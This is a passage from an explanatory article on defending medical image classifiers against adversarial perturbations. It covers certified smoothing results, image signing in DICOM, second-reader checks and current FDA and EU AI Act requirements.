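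Attacks on medical classifiers are longer than the radius of 0.32. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a standard colour input by one brightness level gives a length of √150,528 / 255, or 1.52, nearly five times the radius. For an X-ray with a single grey channel, the length is 0.88, still well outside the radius. The perturbations Finlayson and colleagues used, with an ε of 0.02, could reach a length of 7.8.

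More noise would enlarge the radius but make the image harder to recognise. Software can only estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. If 10,000 copies all receive the same diagnosis, p_A is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. To cover a perturbation of length 1.52, σ would have to be about 0.48, or 121 of the 256 brightness levels. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. However, the length of a one-level perturbation also grows with the number of pixels.

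### Smoothing on medical images

Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, in *PromptSmooth*, measured guaranteed accuracy on medical images. They used vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each diagnosis. In one version, the researchers adjusted the descriptions using 16 noisy training images per class and then kept them fixed. The certified accuracy below is the share of images that the smoothed model diagnosed correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius:

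| Radius | Same length spread evenly, in brightness levels | Colon tissue, nine classes: clean, certified | COVID-19 X-rays, two classes: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 81.2%, 78.2% | 66.8%, 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 75.6%, 52.2% | 52.0%, 47.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 75.6%, 35.6% | 52.0%, 42.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 50.4%, 26.4% | not reported |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 50.4%, 17.6% | not reported |

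The guarantee covers only 17.6% of the tissue images against a change of about one brightness level everywhere, and the noise has already reduced clean accuracy to 50.4%. On the X-rays, clean accuracy is close to chance at radii of 0.5 and above. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have an unlimited guaranteed radius, so a certified accuracy near chance offers no real protection.

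Hussein and colleagues report much better figures for their full method, including 45.6% certified accuracy on tissue at a radius of 1.5. But this method also readjusts the descriptions for each test image, so a perturbation could change the classifier as well as the image. The theorem assumes that the same underlying classifier judges the original and the attacked image, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee those results.

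*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) also uses a vote over predictions on noisy copies of an image, and it works with an existing diagnostic network without retraining. It turns random pixels in each copy black or white, then applies a filter that replaces each pixel with the median value among its neighbours. On COVID-19 X-rays, with a low noise level, accuracy was 91.6% on clean images and 91.4% under a PGD attack of 16/255. Processing a hundred copies took a tenth of a second.

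These figures are not guarantees, because the formula above applies to Gaussian noise. Xu and colleagues also computed the attack against the bare network rather than the vote. With a little more noise, accuracy was 77.4% on clean images but 89.4% on the most strongly attacked ones. An attacker who knew about the vote could do more damage by leaving the images unchanged, so these perturbations were not the worst ones for the vote.

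A valid guarantee for the diagnosis does not cover the classifier's confidence in it, which may decide whether a doctor looks at the image. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to set an upper limit on how far a classifier's confidence can drift from its actual accuracy under perturbations of length up to 0.1. Their limit depends on how steeply the confidence changes, which they estimate from the gradient at the original image. The limit can fail because the confidence may change more steeply nearby. In tests on 11 medical image collections, it held for 90% to 99% of the confidence ranges when the test images resembled those used to set it. For a ResNet-18 under PGD, it held for only 23% when the test images differed.

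Smoothing can also be applied to feature-based methods, because the theorem assumes nothing about the classifier. A hospital could run a random forest that uses radiomic features on noisy copies of an image and take the majority vote, although noise may disrupt features such as local binary patterns. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to models that outline structures in scans, a step that many feature-based systems depend on. Smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its answers, and the guaranteed radius is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. In the earlier linear example, that distance is 3 / 3.88, or 0.77, about half the length of the one-level attack that defeated the classifier.

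### Checking that nobody has changed the file

After evading five defences, Levy and colleagues suggested protecting the hospital's systems and signing its images instead. A digital signature starts with a hash, a short string of bits calculated from the whole file. Changing one pixel by one brightness level gives a completely different hash, so a perturbation too faint for any statistical detector is as easy to catch as a crude forgery.

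The scanner signs the hash with a secret key, because an intruder who replaces the image could also replace an unsigned hash. Before running the classifier, the hospital's software recalculates the hash and uses the scanner's public key to check the signature. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, allows such signatures to cover the pixels and other chosen parts of the file.

Signatures would stop an intruder who perturbs images in the archive or on the way to the classifier. They would also weaken the extortion scheme that Cuocolo describes, since a hospital with signed images could identify the genuine ones itself. If the signature covers the patient's identity and the time of the scan, it also exposes a scan that someone has moved to another patient's record.

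Digital signatures can't show that what the scanner or camera recorded was genuine. If a dermatologist puts a printed patch beside a mole, or photographs someone else's mole, the image still gets a valid signature. So does an image that malicious software alters inside the scanner before signing. A person may notice the patch, but in the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagine, the insurer may have nobody looking at the photographs.

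Legitimate processing, such as compressing an image or removing the patient's name, is a more common problem because it can invalidate the signature, depending on what the signature covers. Each system that makes such a change has to check the old signature and add a new one, and its key then becomes another target for attackers. Neethunath and colleagues note that signatures require control over how images are created and distributed, and can't be used to verify older, unsigned images.

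DICOM makes digital signatures optional, so a scanner can follow the standard without signing anything. Routine use seems rare, but reliable figures are hard to find.

### A second reader

A hospital could also compare the deep network's diagnosis with that of a feature-based classifier. A perturbation computed for one may not fool the other, and it is harder for an attacker to make both give the same wrong answer.

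Suppose the network and the feature-based classifier each choose between two diagnoses, and on clean images the network is right 95% of the time and the feature-based classifier 85%. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. That happens on 10% of clean images if the network errs only where the other classifier does, and on 20% if they never err on the same image. A doctor would therefore have 1,000 to 2,000 disagreements to settle in 10,000 clean images. If an attack flips the network's correct answers and doesn't affect the feature-based classifier, they will disagree on roughly 85% of the attacked images. Disagreement is a useful reason to ask a doctor, but it is too common on clean images to be a good reason to suspect an attack.

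If there are only two possible diagnoses and two readers disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one or why. Their agreement is reassuring only if they fail independently. The experiment by Hsain and colleagues suggests they may not, because perturbations computed on a deep network also misled a linear classifier on HOG features. If both readers rely on the same segmentation program, an attack on that program could mislead them both.

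A doctor is a more independent reader, since a faint perturbation should hardly affect a person's diagnosis, but only if the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's. If the two diagnoses differ, adversarial training may help the doctor understand why. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate how well saliency maps pointed to the disease, on a scale from 0 to 5. On chest X-rays, the average was 0.57 for ordinary networks, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 with two sets of normalisation parameters. They did not test whether the better maps led to better diagnoses.

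### What regulators require

In the US, a 2022 law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to have plans for finding and fixing security flaws, and to list the software components they use. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on medical device cybersecurity recommends checking that nobody has modified incoming data in transit or in storage. An image signature is one way to do that. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI lists model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification, among the threats manufacturers should consider.

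Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause mistakes, which it calls adversarial examples. A medical device with AI counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as with most diagnostic software. When the Act passed in 2024, the requirement was due to apply to these devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2, 2028. Under either date, the requirement does not yet bind manufacturers in December 2026.

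Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy under attack and names no attack that a classifier must withstand. A manufacturer that tested the skin-lesion version of ResNet-50 could report 66.2% accuracy under ordinary PGD or 27.9% under improved PGD, at the same perturbation budget.
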